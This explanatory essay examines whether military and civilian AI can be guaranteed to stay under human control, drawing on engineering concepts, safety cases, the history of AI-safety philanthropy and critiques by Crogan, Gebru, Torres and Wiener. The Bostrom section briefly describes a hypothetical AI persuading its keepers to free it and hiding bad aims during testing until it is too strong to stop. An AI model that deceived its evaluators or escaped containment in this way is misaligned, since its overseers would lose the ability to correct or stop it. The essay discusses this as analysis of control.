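# Guaranteed control of military and civilian AI, and the limits of mastering machines

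## What would guaranteed control of a machine mean?

Guaranteed control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the goal of building AI systems that stay under human direction, and of showing before anyone uses them that they will. It covers military systems, such as software that picks out vehicles in drone video, and civilian ones, such as self-driving cars and chatbots. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices go through rigorous certification, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems that could do as much damage should meet standards at least as strict. Critics reply that complex machines fail in ways no designer can list in advance, so promising a guarantee overestimates what engineering can do. Both "control" and "guarantee" have several meanings, and whether a claim is plausible can depend on which meaning is used.

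### Four senses of control

In control engineering, control means adjusting a machine's input to make its output behave as desired. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) extends the idea to any two systems, saying that A controls B if A can influence B to bring about the states A wants. For a person in charge of a machine, this involves four conditions: the machine obeys commands, the person can stop it, the person can predict what it will do, and its effects stay within limits set beforehand.

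For example, a small reconnaissance drone might fly along a road while software on board labels each vehicle in view as a car, a truck or a tank and puts the tanks on a shared map. The drone obeys its operator by flying the route it receives. A recall button brings it home as long as the radio link holds. If the link is jammed, the drone keeps carrying out its last order and nobody can stop it. Its flight path is easy to predict, but nobody can say beforehand how the software will label a tractor half buried in snow. An ordinary program keeps the drone inside a box on the map, which limits where it can crash but does not stop a false "tank" label from reaching the shared map and drawing artillery fire.

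Control of a machine can mean several things. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls onto the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because the passenger would benefit from exercise. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats explicit and delegated control as unacceptable, because a machine that takes orders literally does damage by complying and a fully delegated one no longer follows anyone's orders. It uses "loss of control" only for failures of the other two types, where a system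 should interpret an order sensibly or work out the intention behind it.

Being able to stop a machine is also different from having a machine that behaves well. *Position* (2026), a paper on controllability, distinguishes alignment, which shapes how a system behaves by default, from controllability, which is whether the system stays under explicit authority when its default behaviour is unsafe or in dispute. A drone whose labels are nearly always right may still lack a working recall button. An agent, an AI system that takes many steps toward a goal by using software tools or machines, is even harder to stop, because it may already have sent messages or moved money by the time someone intervenes. Diplomats who debate weapons ask for several of these conditions at once when they call for meaningful human control, a contested standard that requires a person to understand, decide on and be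 able to stop a weapon's use of force.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most writing on the subject looks only at the machine. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees and depends on whose control is at issue. A drone operator may have full command of her aircraft while her general, swamped with false sightings, has lost control of the battle. People can lose this kind of control without any machine gaining it. The definition is too broad to be a good basis for an engineering test, since it applies equally to a farmer or a political party, but it covers whether people can achieve their goals, which a stop button does not ensure. Control in any of these senses is also not the same as safety, because people often make unsafe choices themselves, as *Impossibility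 Results in AI* points out.

### How a neural network gets its behaviour

A programmer might have given an old-fashioned vehicle detector a rule to label an outline a tank if it is longer than six metres and has a turret. The drone's detector is instead a learned system, usually a neural network, which means its behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from hand-written rules like this one.

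A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters it as about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel. In a basic network, each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own set of weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on, until the last layer produces a score for each label. The weights are the parameters, and there may be millions or billions of them. Training sets their values in a loop:

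1. Engineers start with random weights, so the first labels are no better than guesses.
2. They run a batch of photographs through the network, each of which a person has already labelled.
3. A formula called the loss turns the distance between the network's scores and the correct labels into a single number, which is larger the worse the scores are.
4. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and the computer moves every weight slightly that way. In symbols, the new weight is w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size.
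5. The computer repeats this with new batches, often millions of times, until errors on photographs kept out of the training stop falling. The engineers then freeze the weights.

The training loop checks whether an answer is right, regardless of why. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler retells a story, possibly a legend, about a network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. Most photographs of enemy tanks had cloudy skies and most photographs of friendly tanks had clear skies, so the network learned to detect clouds.

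An inspector could have caught such a mistake in a written rule by reading it. She can object to the six-metre rule, for example, because some trucks have cranes that resemble turrets. She can't object to a weight of −0.037 in the same way, because it has no meaning apart from the millions of other weights it combines with, and it may play a part in recognising cars, trucks and tanks alike. She can see every parameter but has no statement of the rule they form together. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such statements by breaking a network's internal workings into parts that people can understand, so far with partial success.

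The hidden rule can differ from the human one in ways that ordinary use would never reveal. Wheeler describes an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues with a network that sorted photographs into cars and not-cars. The researchers altered pictures of cars by amounts too small for the eye to notice, and the network classified the altered pictures as not-cars. Engineers can add such pictures to the training set, but Wheeler suspects that this moves the errors elsewhere, like flattening a lump under a carpet.

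### Specifications, checks and glitches

If nobody can read the rule, the alternative is to state what the system must do and compare its behaviour with that. A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do. Verification checks that the system meets the specification, and validation checks that the specification captures what people need in the real setting. Suppose the drone's specification requires the right label on 95 of every 100 test photographs. Testers verify the drone by counting its correct labels. They validate the specification by asking whether the soldiers could accept the other five if those were ambulances marked as tanks.

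A system can score well on a test and still be unusable in the field. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to run image recognition over drone video, sent some of its first algorithms to American forces in Somalia. The reporter Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software judged each still frame separately, so the marks around objects flickered on and off as the video ran. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. A test that scored single frames could have missed this problem and rated the software well.

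Writing a good specification gets harder as the task gets more open. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on rival ideas of control, traces the difficulty to a mid-twentieth-century warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that what people specify in advance doesn't cover everything a program does when it runs. "Stay inside this box" is easy to put into mathematics, but "do no harm" is hard because, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede, people disagree about which cases count as harm, and measurable stand-ins for harm tend to stop matching it once a system optimises for them.

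Even a well-specified system can face distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, describe a case from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the image recognition that American forces brought to the war was not suited to the country, snow or tanks. The team gathered more satellite images, retrained the algorithms overnight and began to find the tanks heading for Kyiv. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of reporting by Bloomberg, an earlier version of Maven identified about 60% of objects in tests, against 84% for human analysts, and did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training data. The Ukrainian case shows that engineers can adapt a system to a shift quickly once they notice it, but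 a guarantee made before deployment has to cover the time before they notice.

A glitch, finally, is a failure that nobody intended or foresaw. It can come from one faulty part, such as a cracked lens that blurs the drone's pictures, which can be fixed by finding and replacing the part. It can also come from parts that each work as designed but interact badly. In March 2018 a self-driving test car owned by Uber, with a safety driver on board, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. According to Wheeler, the software detected her about six seconds before impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About one second before impact it determined that the car had to brake hard, but no automatic emergency braking was available, because the engineers had feared that false alarms would make the car brake erratically, and Uber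 had switched off the manufacturer's emergency brake to keep the two systems from conflicting. The changing classification was a weakness in one part, but the lack of emergency braking came from decisions that each had a sensible reason, not from a malfunction.

### Three strengths of guarantee

A guarantee is a claim that a system will meet a stated requirement under stated assumptions, backed by proof or by a bound on the chance of failure. Engineers also rely on safety cases, which are looser but are often called guarantees in everyday speech. None of these rules out every failure, and engineers in older fields never expected that. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade, though not to zero.

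Proof is the strongest of the three. Guaranteed safe AI, as Dalrymple and colleagues call their scheme, has three components: a specification, a world model (a mathematical description of the environment), and a verifier, which produces a proof or a numerical bound that others can audit. For the drone's box, the world model would include the highest wind speed, the state of the battery and the error of the satellite navigation. A proof could then show that the drone stays inside the box under every combination of these that the model allows, including combinations never tested in flight. Proofs about the image network are much harder to get, partly because nobody has defined a tank in terms of pixels.

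The proof guarantees the real drone's behavior only if the model is accurate. If an enemy feeds the drone a false position, the drone leaves the box even though the mathematics is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues note a similar failure in formally verified systems, which attackers have broken into by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They also calculate how an imperfect model weakens the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of only (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system complies. If ε is one in ten thousand, that confidence is about 90% after a thousand steps and about 37% after ten thousand. They respond to critics that every method of making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a real advantage because an inspector can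 dispute a written assumption, but the assumption may still be false.

A statistical bound is instead based on trials. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver having to step in, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The confidence level quantifies that "probably". If failures occur independently at a constant rate of one per million miles, a car has about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so such a run supports the claim with only 63% confidence. For 95% confidence, the car needs to drive about three million miles without a failure. Even at a rate of one failure per million miles, a fleet that drives a billion miles would have about a thousand failures.

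The bound also assumes that road conditions will stay similar to those in the trial. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, so the cars themselves could make the test results invalid. Hostile users are a worse problem because they deliberately look for inputs that the testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its precautions within a day.

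A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It may contain proofs, statistical bounds, design records, expert judgement and maintenance plans. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the argument, the evidence, the objective and the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument is valid. The objective has to be an outcome, so following a standard or testing with the best available methods is not enough by itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

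The weakness of a safety case is that people can write a persuasive argument that a dangerous machine is safe. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with an outside firm as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) found it full of errors and concluded that it "missed the key dangers". In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled a large amount of paper that declared the aircraft safe when it "manifestly was not".

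Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues fear that AI developers may drift into it. They argue that many safety cases for advanced AI focus on release: the developer tests a finished model, finds no problem serious enough to block deployment, and declares it fit to deploy. In aviation, the safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the aircraft retires. Those decisions make the aircraft safe, and test flights are one check among many. The criticism applies most strongly to learned systems, because an inspector can learn so little by examining a finished model.

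### Control, checking and steering

People arguing about guaranteed control often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether people can, in principle, keep a learned system fully under control, whether anyone can check this before deployment, and whether outsiders can influence the people who build such systems. A network might be safe even if nobody can show it. A company might not use a sound method of checking because it would cause a year's delay. Uber similarly turned off the emergency brake that came with its test car.

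The third task is steering, which means influencing what people build, how fast and under which conditions, through money, research, persuasion or law. Dalrymple and colleagues, who put more faith in proof than most, accept that steering is a separate problem, since technical solutions are not enough unless people adopt them worldwide.

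## Who set out to steer AI toward safety, and why do critics call the aim idealistic?

Technology entrepreneurs were the first to spend large sums on steering AI toward safety. They took many of their ideas from futurists, writers who forecast where technology will lead and who expected machines to outthink people one day. The entrepreneurs believed someone had to work out in advance how to keep such machines under control. Some critics call this hope idealistic because they think nobody can prevent every fault in advance. Others use the word to object that a few rich donors shouldn't decide what counts as a safe machine.

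### From a docile machine to the control problem

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a machine better than itself, which could then design an even better one. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) quotes Good's conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

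Good gave no method for making the machine docile and hoped to learn from the machine how to control it. Even so, his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The writer James Barrat later reported that in 1998 Good thought "extinction" might be a better word than "survival". Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* objects that Good was extrapolating rather than reporting something he had observed, and that people repeated the idea until it "acquired the weight of prophecy".

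The inventor Ray Kurzweil's bestsellers brought the idea to a wider public in the 1990s. It also spread among the Extropians, a group of transhumanists who hoped that technology would conquer disease, ageing and the limits of human intelligence. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, discovered the group on an email list as a graduate student. He helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and in 2002 he introduced the term existential risk for threats to humanity's potential to become the posthumans the movement hoped for (Public Seminar, 2026). Critics object to this origin because it builds one group's hopes into the meaning of safety. Under Bostrom's definition, a world where people live well but never become posthuman might count as a catastrophe.

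Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known account of this worry, which he called the control problem. He sorted possible solutions into two kinds. Capability control limits what a machine can do, for example by sealing it in a computer with no network connection or by fitting tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection tries to shape the machine's goals. Bostrom found weaknesses in both. A clever machine could persuade its keepers to let it out. A machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Good behaviour during tests would prove little, because a machine with bad aims could hide them until it was too strong to stop. He concluded that people needed a solution before they built a superintelligent machine, and that they might get only one attempt.

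Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 in the hope of bringing about superintelligence, according to Arc. He later decided that such a machine would not be friendly unless somebody designed it to be, and the institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began studying how to control it.

Yudkowsky's readers also influenced where charitable money went. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with each donation, usually date their movement to 2011, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill named it, and trace its ideas to Peter Singer's 1972 argument about global poverty. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) objects that this history leaves out the movement's roots in AI circles. Yudkowsky had started two blogs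 in the 2000s to improve human reasoning, so that some people would be smart enough to create and control intelligent machines.

### Money and open letters

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, was one of the first donors. He told Edge that he went from writing computer games to working on the file-sharing program Kazaa and then Skype. He used money he had made to help found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in the United States in 2014. He also invested in DeepMind and later in Anthropic, which both build the kind of system he worries about.

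In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on beneficial AI, which thousands of people signed, many of them AI researchers. The letter said that AI systems must do what people want them to do, and it came with a list of research priorities. Four of these concerned control: verification, validity (also called validation), security against tampering by outsiders, and control itself, meaning what people can do after they discover they built a system wrong.

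Elon Musk gave the institute 10 million dollars that month, and by July it had awarded about 7 million dollars to 37 research teams. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, added about 1.2 million. Its early write-up, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, recommended Bostrom's book for its account of one kind of accident. In 2017 the funder gave 30 million dollars to OpenAI, which Musk and others had founded as a non-profit and which later changed its form. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board, which gave the funder some influence over the company's approach to safety.

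In the institute's second letter of 2015, Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and other signatories asked governments to ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They wanted to prevent a military AI arms race, and they did not claim that engineers could make such weapons safe.

The requests grew stronger as AI improved. In March 2023 the institute published a letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months while they agreed on safety protocols that would make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. No laboratory paused, and Musk, who signed the letter, registered his own AI company that month. In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus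 that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for it.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, argues that governments should block the development of autonomous, general-purpose machines that are smarter than people, and allow powerful systems only under guaranteed human control. He does not think today's methods can guarantee such control. Language models learned abilities that their trainers neither predicted nor intended, and he calls systems built this way unpredictable "even in principle". But he thinks engineers could build other systems with guaranteed limits on their behaviour.

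### The charge of idealism, step by step

Written out as an argument, the charge that these efforts are idealistic runs:

1. To guarantee that an AI system is safe, people must foresee the ways in which it can fail and shut them out before anyone uses it.
2. Complex learned systems fail in ways that nobody foresaw.
3. The donors and futurists who steer AI toward safety promise such a guarantee, or take it for granted.
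4. Therefore they are counting on something that nobody can deliver, and their aim is idealistic.

Examples support the second premise, such as the Uber car in Tempe, where sensible decisions together led to a death. The first premise is too strong as stated, because engineers can limit the effects of a failure without foreseeing its cause. For example, a separate device on the reconnaissance drone could cut the motors whenever the drone leaves its assigned area. The device would work whether a software bug, a gust of wind or a frozen sensor made the drone leave.

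A critic can answer that the device itself may fail in an unforeseen way. It is also unclear what limits would contain a chatbot that advises millions of people. So the premise should be that to guarantee safety, people must foresee either the failures or a set of limits within which any failure is tolerable. Engineers can meet that condition for some machines, but it is much harder to meet for a general-purpose system, which can do damage in as many ways as a person can.

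The argument also depends on how bad a glitch has to be to break the guarantee. A drone that mislabels a tractor hasn't broken a guarantee that it will stay within set bounds. Any unforeseen failure refutes a promise that nothing will go wrong, but only the kind of failure that a narrower promise rules out can refute that promise.

### Perfect control or control good enough to proceed

The third premise, about what particular people believed, has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that donors and futurists assume people can make AI free of faults. Noema's *What Tech Futurists Get Wrong About Human Autonomy* comes close to this charge when it accuses enthusiasts of AI and of blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, of wanting to "abstract away human fallibility in service of a fully automated vision of perfection". That description fits people who want to automate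 decisions better than people who fund research on how automation goes wrong.

The donors' own texts give little support to the strong version of the aim. Good attached a condition to his forecast but did not claim that anyone could meet it. Bostrom spent much of a book on how methods of control could fail. The 2015 research priorities include a heading for systems that turn out to be wrong after people have built them. "Safe beyond a reasonable doubt" is less absolute than it sounds, because it borrows its standard of proof from the criminal courts, which still convict some innocent people.

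Open Philanthropy doesn't assume its grants will succeed either. Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, wrote in 2016 that it was open to funding work with a more than 90% chance of failing if the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. If a grant lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people from 10% to 9.9%, it would save eight million lives in expectation. By this reasoning, even a small improvement can justify a grant, but nobody can measure whether a grant moved the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, or in which direction.

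In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) explains why numbers like these are hard to constrain. He attributes the bold predictions the field has made since its early days to vague core assumptions, the worldviews of the people involved and the temptation to profit from the turmoil around AI. Such vagueness affects gloomy forecasts as much as hopeful ones. Without a precise definition of superintelligence, nobody can tell how much a grant has helped to control it.

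In the weak version of the third premise, donors assume only that people can control AI well enough to go on building it. This fits what many of them did. Good wanted the machine built early. Tallinn invested in AI companies, Open Philanthropy gave money to one, and Musk helped to found one and later started another. They could argue that others would build the technology anyway, so it was better to have cautious people involved. But that policy depends on research on control keeping up with the machines and on companies acting on the results. A critic can doubt that these things will happen without accusing anyone of believing in perfect control.

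### Crogan and the swarm

In *Visions of Swarming Robots*, Patrick Crogan asks whether a person can supervise machines that act too fast to follow. His chapter appeared in Heffernan's *Cyborg Futures* (2019), a collection on the culture of robotics and AI. It is about military planners, not philanthropists, but it bears directly on the weak version because the planners also expect oversight to be good enough.

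Crogan starts from the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who held that human intelligence is intermittent. Aristotle had distinguished three kinds of soul: a vegetative one that feeds and reproduces, a sensitive one that perceives and reacts, and a noetic one that thinks. Stiegler treated thinking as a potential that people realise only some of the time. For much of the day they react and follow habits, as animals do, but occasionally they stop to ask whether a habit is good. A culture stays alive because its members can question its routines, even though nobody could question all of them at once.

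Stiegler also held that thinking depends on technique, meaning the tools and records that people make. He took this from the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who described how humans moved functions of the body into objects, such as the work of the fist into the hammer and memory into books. Each generation learns to think with the tools and records that earlier ones left. Since there was never a purely human intelligence for machines to corrupt or armies to return to, Crogan asks which mixture of people and machines leaves room for reflection.

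He raises this question about *The Coming Swarm*, a 2014 report by Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre recommends moving from direct human control of each robot to a system in which people supervise the mission and the robots manoeuvre and carry out tasks on their own. The model is the ant colony, where each ant follows a scent trail and may strengthen it, and thousands of these simple acts lead the colony to food without any ant having a plan. Engineers call this emergence, meaning that the behaviour of the whole is not written into any of its parts. Emergence makes swarms attractive to planners, but it also means that a commander can know the rule each robot follows and still not know what the swarm will do.

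Crogan accuses the report of "voluntary stupidity", by which he means choosing not to think about what one could know. Scharre's animated illustrations show swarms advancing across sea and land with no villages, farmers or wedding parties, and Crogan finds no substantial discussion of how robots would tell fighters from civilians. The report also ignores a dispute among American strategists, some of whom argued that drone strikes undermine campaigns that depend on winning over local people. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) criticises futurists on similar grounds, for imagining future weapons in present-day wars and overlooking how the politics of war might change.

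He also objects that soldiers would lose skill. They learn to judge who is an enemy, whom to believe and when to hold fire by making these judgements and reviewing them afterwards. If robots conduct most engagements, fewer people will learn to do this, including those who are supposed to supervise the robots. Crogan cites the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou on a common scene in books on the morality of war, in which a soldier catches an enemy washing and refuses to shoot. Chamayou thinks the soldier refuses because he would have to live with the act. A swarm has no such reason to hold back, so when an army delegates killing to one, it removes an opportunity for a person to refuse.

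The objection about speed comes from the report's own text. Scharre warns that autonomous systems could start "flash wars" by interacting unpredictably and faster than policymakers can decide, and he wants to keep humans in the loop for the most critical decisions. Crogan asks how the supervisors will know what is happening in time to make them. Suppose two hostile swarms each respond to the other within a tenth of a second, and a commander needs ten seconds to understand the situation. The swarms can make about a hundred moves before she gives her first order, so even if she has a stop button, the battle she is responding to will already be over when she presses it.

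This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on supervision, but control may still be possible because people can also act before a crisis. American stock exchanges, for example, automatically halt trading when prices fall too fast, which gives people time to think. Armies could similarly program a swarm to break off after a set number of exchanges of fire. However, two enemies have no shared authority to enforce such a rule, and each would worry that pausing first would mean losing.

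Crogan calls for more steering of technology, by different people, and doesn't conclude that machines are uncontrollable. He argues that citizens of democracies have a duty to intervene when institutions plan wars on their behalf. Following Stiegler, he also argues that people should adopt technical change deliberately instead of adapting to it as animals adapt to the weather.

### Asking for a halt

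Yudkowsky no longer expects control to be good enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, argue that engineers grow modern AI rather than craft it, so nobody chooses the aims a machine acquires in training. They accept the most severe form of the idealism argument's second premise, since they expect a superintelligent machine to have aims that nobody foresaw.

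They also explain why ordinary engineering would not be enough. Engineers usually learn from failures, as when a bridge falls and the next one is built better. A machine that can outwit everyone would not allow a second attempt, so the method of control would have to work the first time, on a machine more capable than any people had tested it on. They compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair once it has left. They propose an international ban on developing such machines, with monitoring of the chips needed to train them. They suggest a threshold as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

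If they are right, the strong and weak versions of the charge become nearly the same for superintelligence, because proceeding would require almost perfect control if a single failure were irreversible. The two versions still differ greatly for the drone, where a failure destroys an aircraft or at worst kills several people. The argument therefore depends on how capable the machine is. It also depends on a forecast, which many researchers reject, that a superintelligent machine would develop its own aims and suddenly gain the power to pursue them.

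Calls for a halt can also seem idealistic, because they rely on governments to restrain one another, even though they no longer assume that engineers can master the machine. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) wants people to postpone building machines with general intelligence until someone can show that they are reliably stable and obedient, and safety "can be guaranteed". He warns readers not to count on this, because such machines would give their makers immense power and the logic of arms races is hard to resist. Aguirre's gates and the 2025 statement face the same obstacle.

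### Who decides what is safe?

Other critics object mainly to the donors' power, whether or not control is possible. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025), the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan asks, following the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, whose interests these projects serve and who decides that they should go ahead. Heffernan argues that debates about autonomous killer robots distract from the arms trade that builds and sells them.

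Her main example is the letter on autonomous weapons, which she dates to 2016. She objects that the signatories wrote as if such weapons were separate from an industry that military money had helped create. Hinton moved to Canada in 1987 to stop taking American military funding, yet he knew armies would use his research. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, took money in 2022 from a $125 million research fund set up by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. She adds that Schmidt promoted AI as the future of war while he served on two government advisory boards and held shares in a military start-up.

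These connections don't show that the letter was wrong. A man who earns his living from AI can still be right that nations should ban a weapon, and Heffernan doesn't defend the weapons. The connections matter more when the same people ask the public to trust their judgement of what is safe enough. Heffernan's broader claim in *Orga is not Mecha* is harder to support. She describes the fear of superintelligent machines as an irrational anxiety and a way for the industry to avoid facing the environmental and social damage it does. But a fear can serve someone's interests and still be well founded, so the psychology behind it doesn't show whether the machines are dangerous.

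In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres combine the complaint about power with a technical argument. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a leading moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace the wish to build artificial general intelligence through these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that its supporters use the language of safety to evade accountability. Their technical argument, which does not depend on that history, is that unlike a system with a defined task, one that is supposed to do everything cannot be properly tested, because nobody can say what the tests should cover. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks.

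The genealogy is a poor guide to what members of these movements now want. Globaia's summary, which draws on Gebru and Torres, lists Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the figures of extropianism. Extropians believed, among other things, that free individuals and markets, not governments, should steer the future. But Yudkowsky now wants governments to monitor computer chips worldwide.

A similar dispute followed the pause letter of 2023. Wertheim's *AI as Symptom and Dream* quotes at length a reply from researchers who had warned about the dangers of language models in a well-known 2021 paper that compared the models to parrots. They were not surprised that a longtermist organisation had written the letter, but were "dismayed" that so many computing professionals had signed it. They wanted rules against the harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data. UMBAU's *Don't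 Believe the (Criti)-hype* complains that the letter spread a mood of doom when the planet had other crises to attend to. Both criticisms apply whether or not anyone can control a future machine.

The two complaints call for different remedies. A proof might keep a drone inside its assigned airspace whoever owns it, but the people living below might still have had no say in where the owner put that airspace. An elected council could have full legitimacy to oversee a swarm and still be as slow as Crogan's supervisors. Better engineering would help with the council's slowness, but it wouldn't give the residents a say. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* addresses this second kind of problem, and argues that the public can't hold the industry to account without confronting the power of firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta.

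Neither of the opposing camps wants anyone to build superintelligence. Gebru and Torres think that fear of it serves the people who want to build it, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would kill everyone. In the Tech Policy Press podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, on which Torres appeared, another speaker found it strange that people treat refusing to build a technology as impossible, since companies decide every day not to build things that wouldn't make a profit.

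## Is the wish to master machines itself a mistake?

Many critics of the donors doubt that people can control advanced machines, or object to the people who would control them. Several philosophers and writers, most of whom wrote earlier, asked whether it makes sense to want to master machines at all. Their arguments differ, and some would still hold if every machine obeyed perfectly, though readers often treat their books together as evidence that technology is out of control.

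### Machines that outrun their critics

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

Wiener's main example was checkers, for which IBM had developed a strong program. The simplest kind of game-playing program gives a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as pieces gained or freedom to move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops periodically to review past games. It calculates which weights fit wins better than losses or draws, and uses them in later games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the person who wrote it.

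Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried about how long this would take. A person controls a machine by seeing what it does, judging it and acting on the judgement. If the machine finishes first, the judgement comes too late, even if the off switch works. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. This can happen even with a slow machine. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

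Wiener concluded that when people can't step in, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He thought this would be hardest in nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

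Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and produces only what people have put in, unless it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* treats the reply as industry pushback at a time when the press was presenting Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had predicted that machines might take over.

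Samuel's point about where a machine's behaviour comes from also holds for learned systems. A neural network does arithmetic, and people chose its training data, its loss and the rule that adjusts its weights. This is a good reason to hold those people responsible for what it does, but it doesn't mean they know what they have put in. In the story about the tank detector, the engineers trained a network on photographs to detect tanks, and it learned to detect clouds instead. Samuel's own program played checkers better than he did, so he could not have listed its good moves in advance. A machine without a will can also still harm its owner, as in the example of the bottle factory.

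Wiener's point about time also holds, and his concession now looks generous, because nobody can yet read a large network's whole rule from its weights, however long they take. But his argument is about people judging a machine while it runs, and people can also set limits beforehand. A fuse melts faster than anyone could reach a switch, and nobody has to watch it. Designers can also make a machine wait for approval before it takes an irreversible step. So Wiener's argument rules out effective supervision of a machine that acts irreversibly before people can judge it. People can still use limits and delays, but these slow the machine down, which an army or a trading firm may not want to accept.

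In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an earlier paper of Wiener's. He thought that events had settled the matter and called Wiener's late fears "largely unjustified". He also noted that in 1952 Wiener had seen no great harm in computers, partly because he expected them to remain severely limited. Wiener had thought them incapable of storing and processing information, which Samuel pointed out had become their main use. This is fair criticism of Wiener as a forecaster, but it is weaker evidence about learned systems, since most computers in use by 1981 ran rules that people had written.

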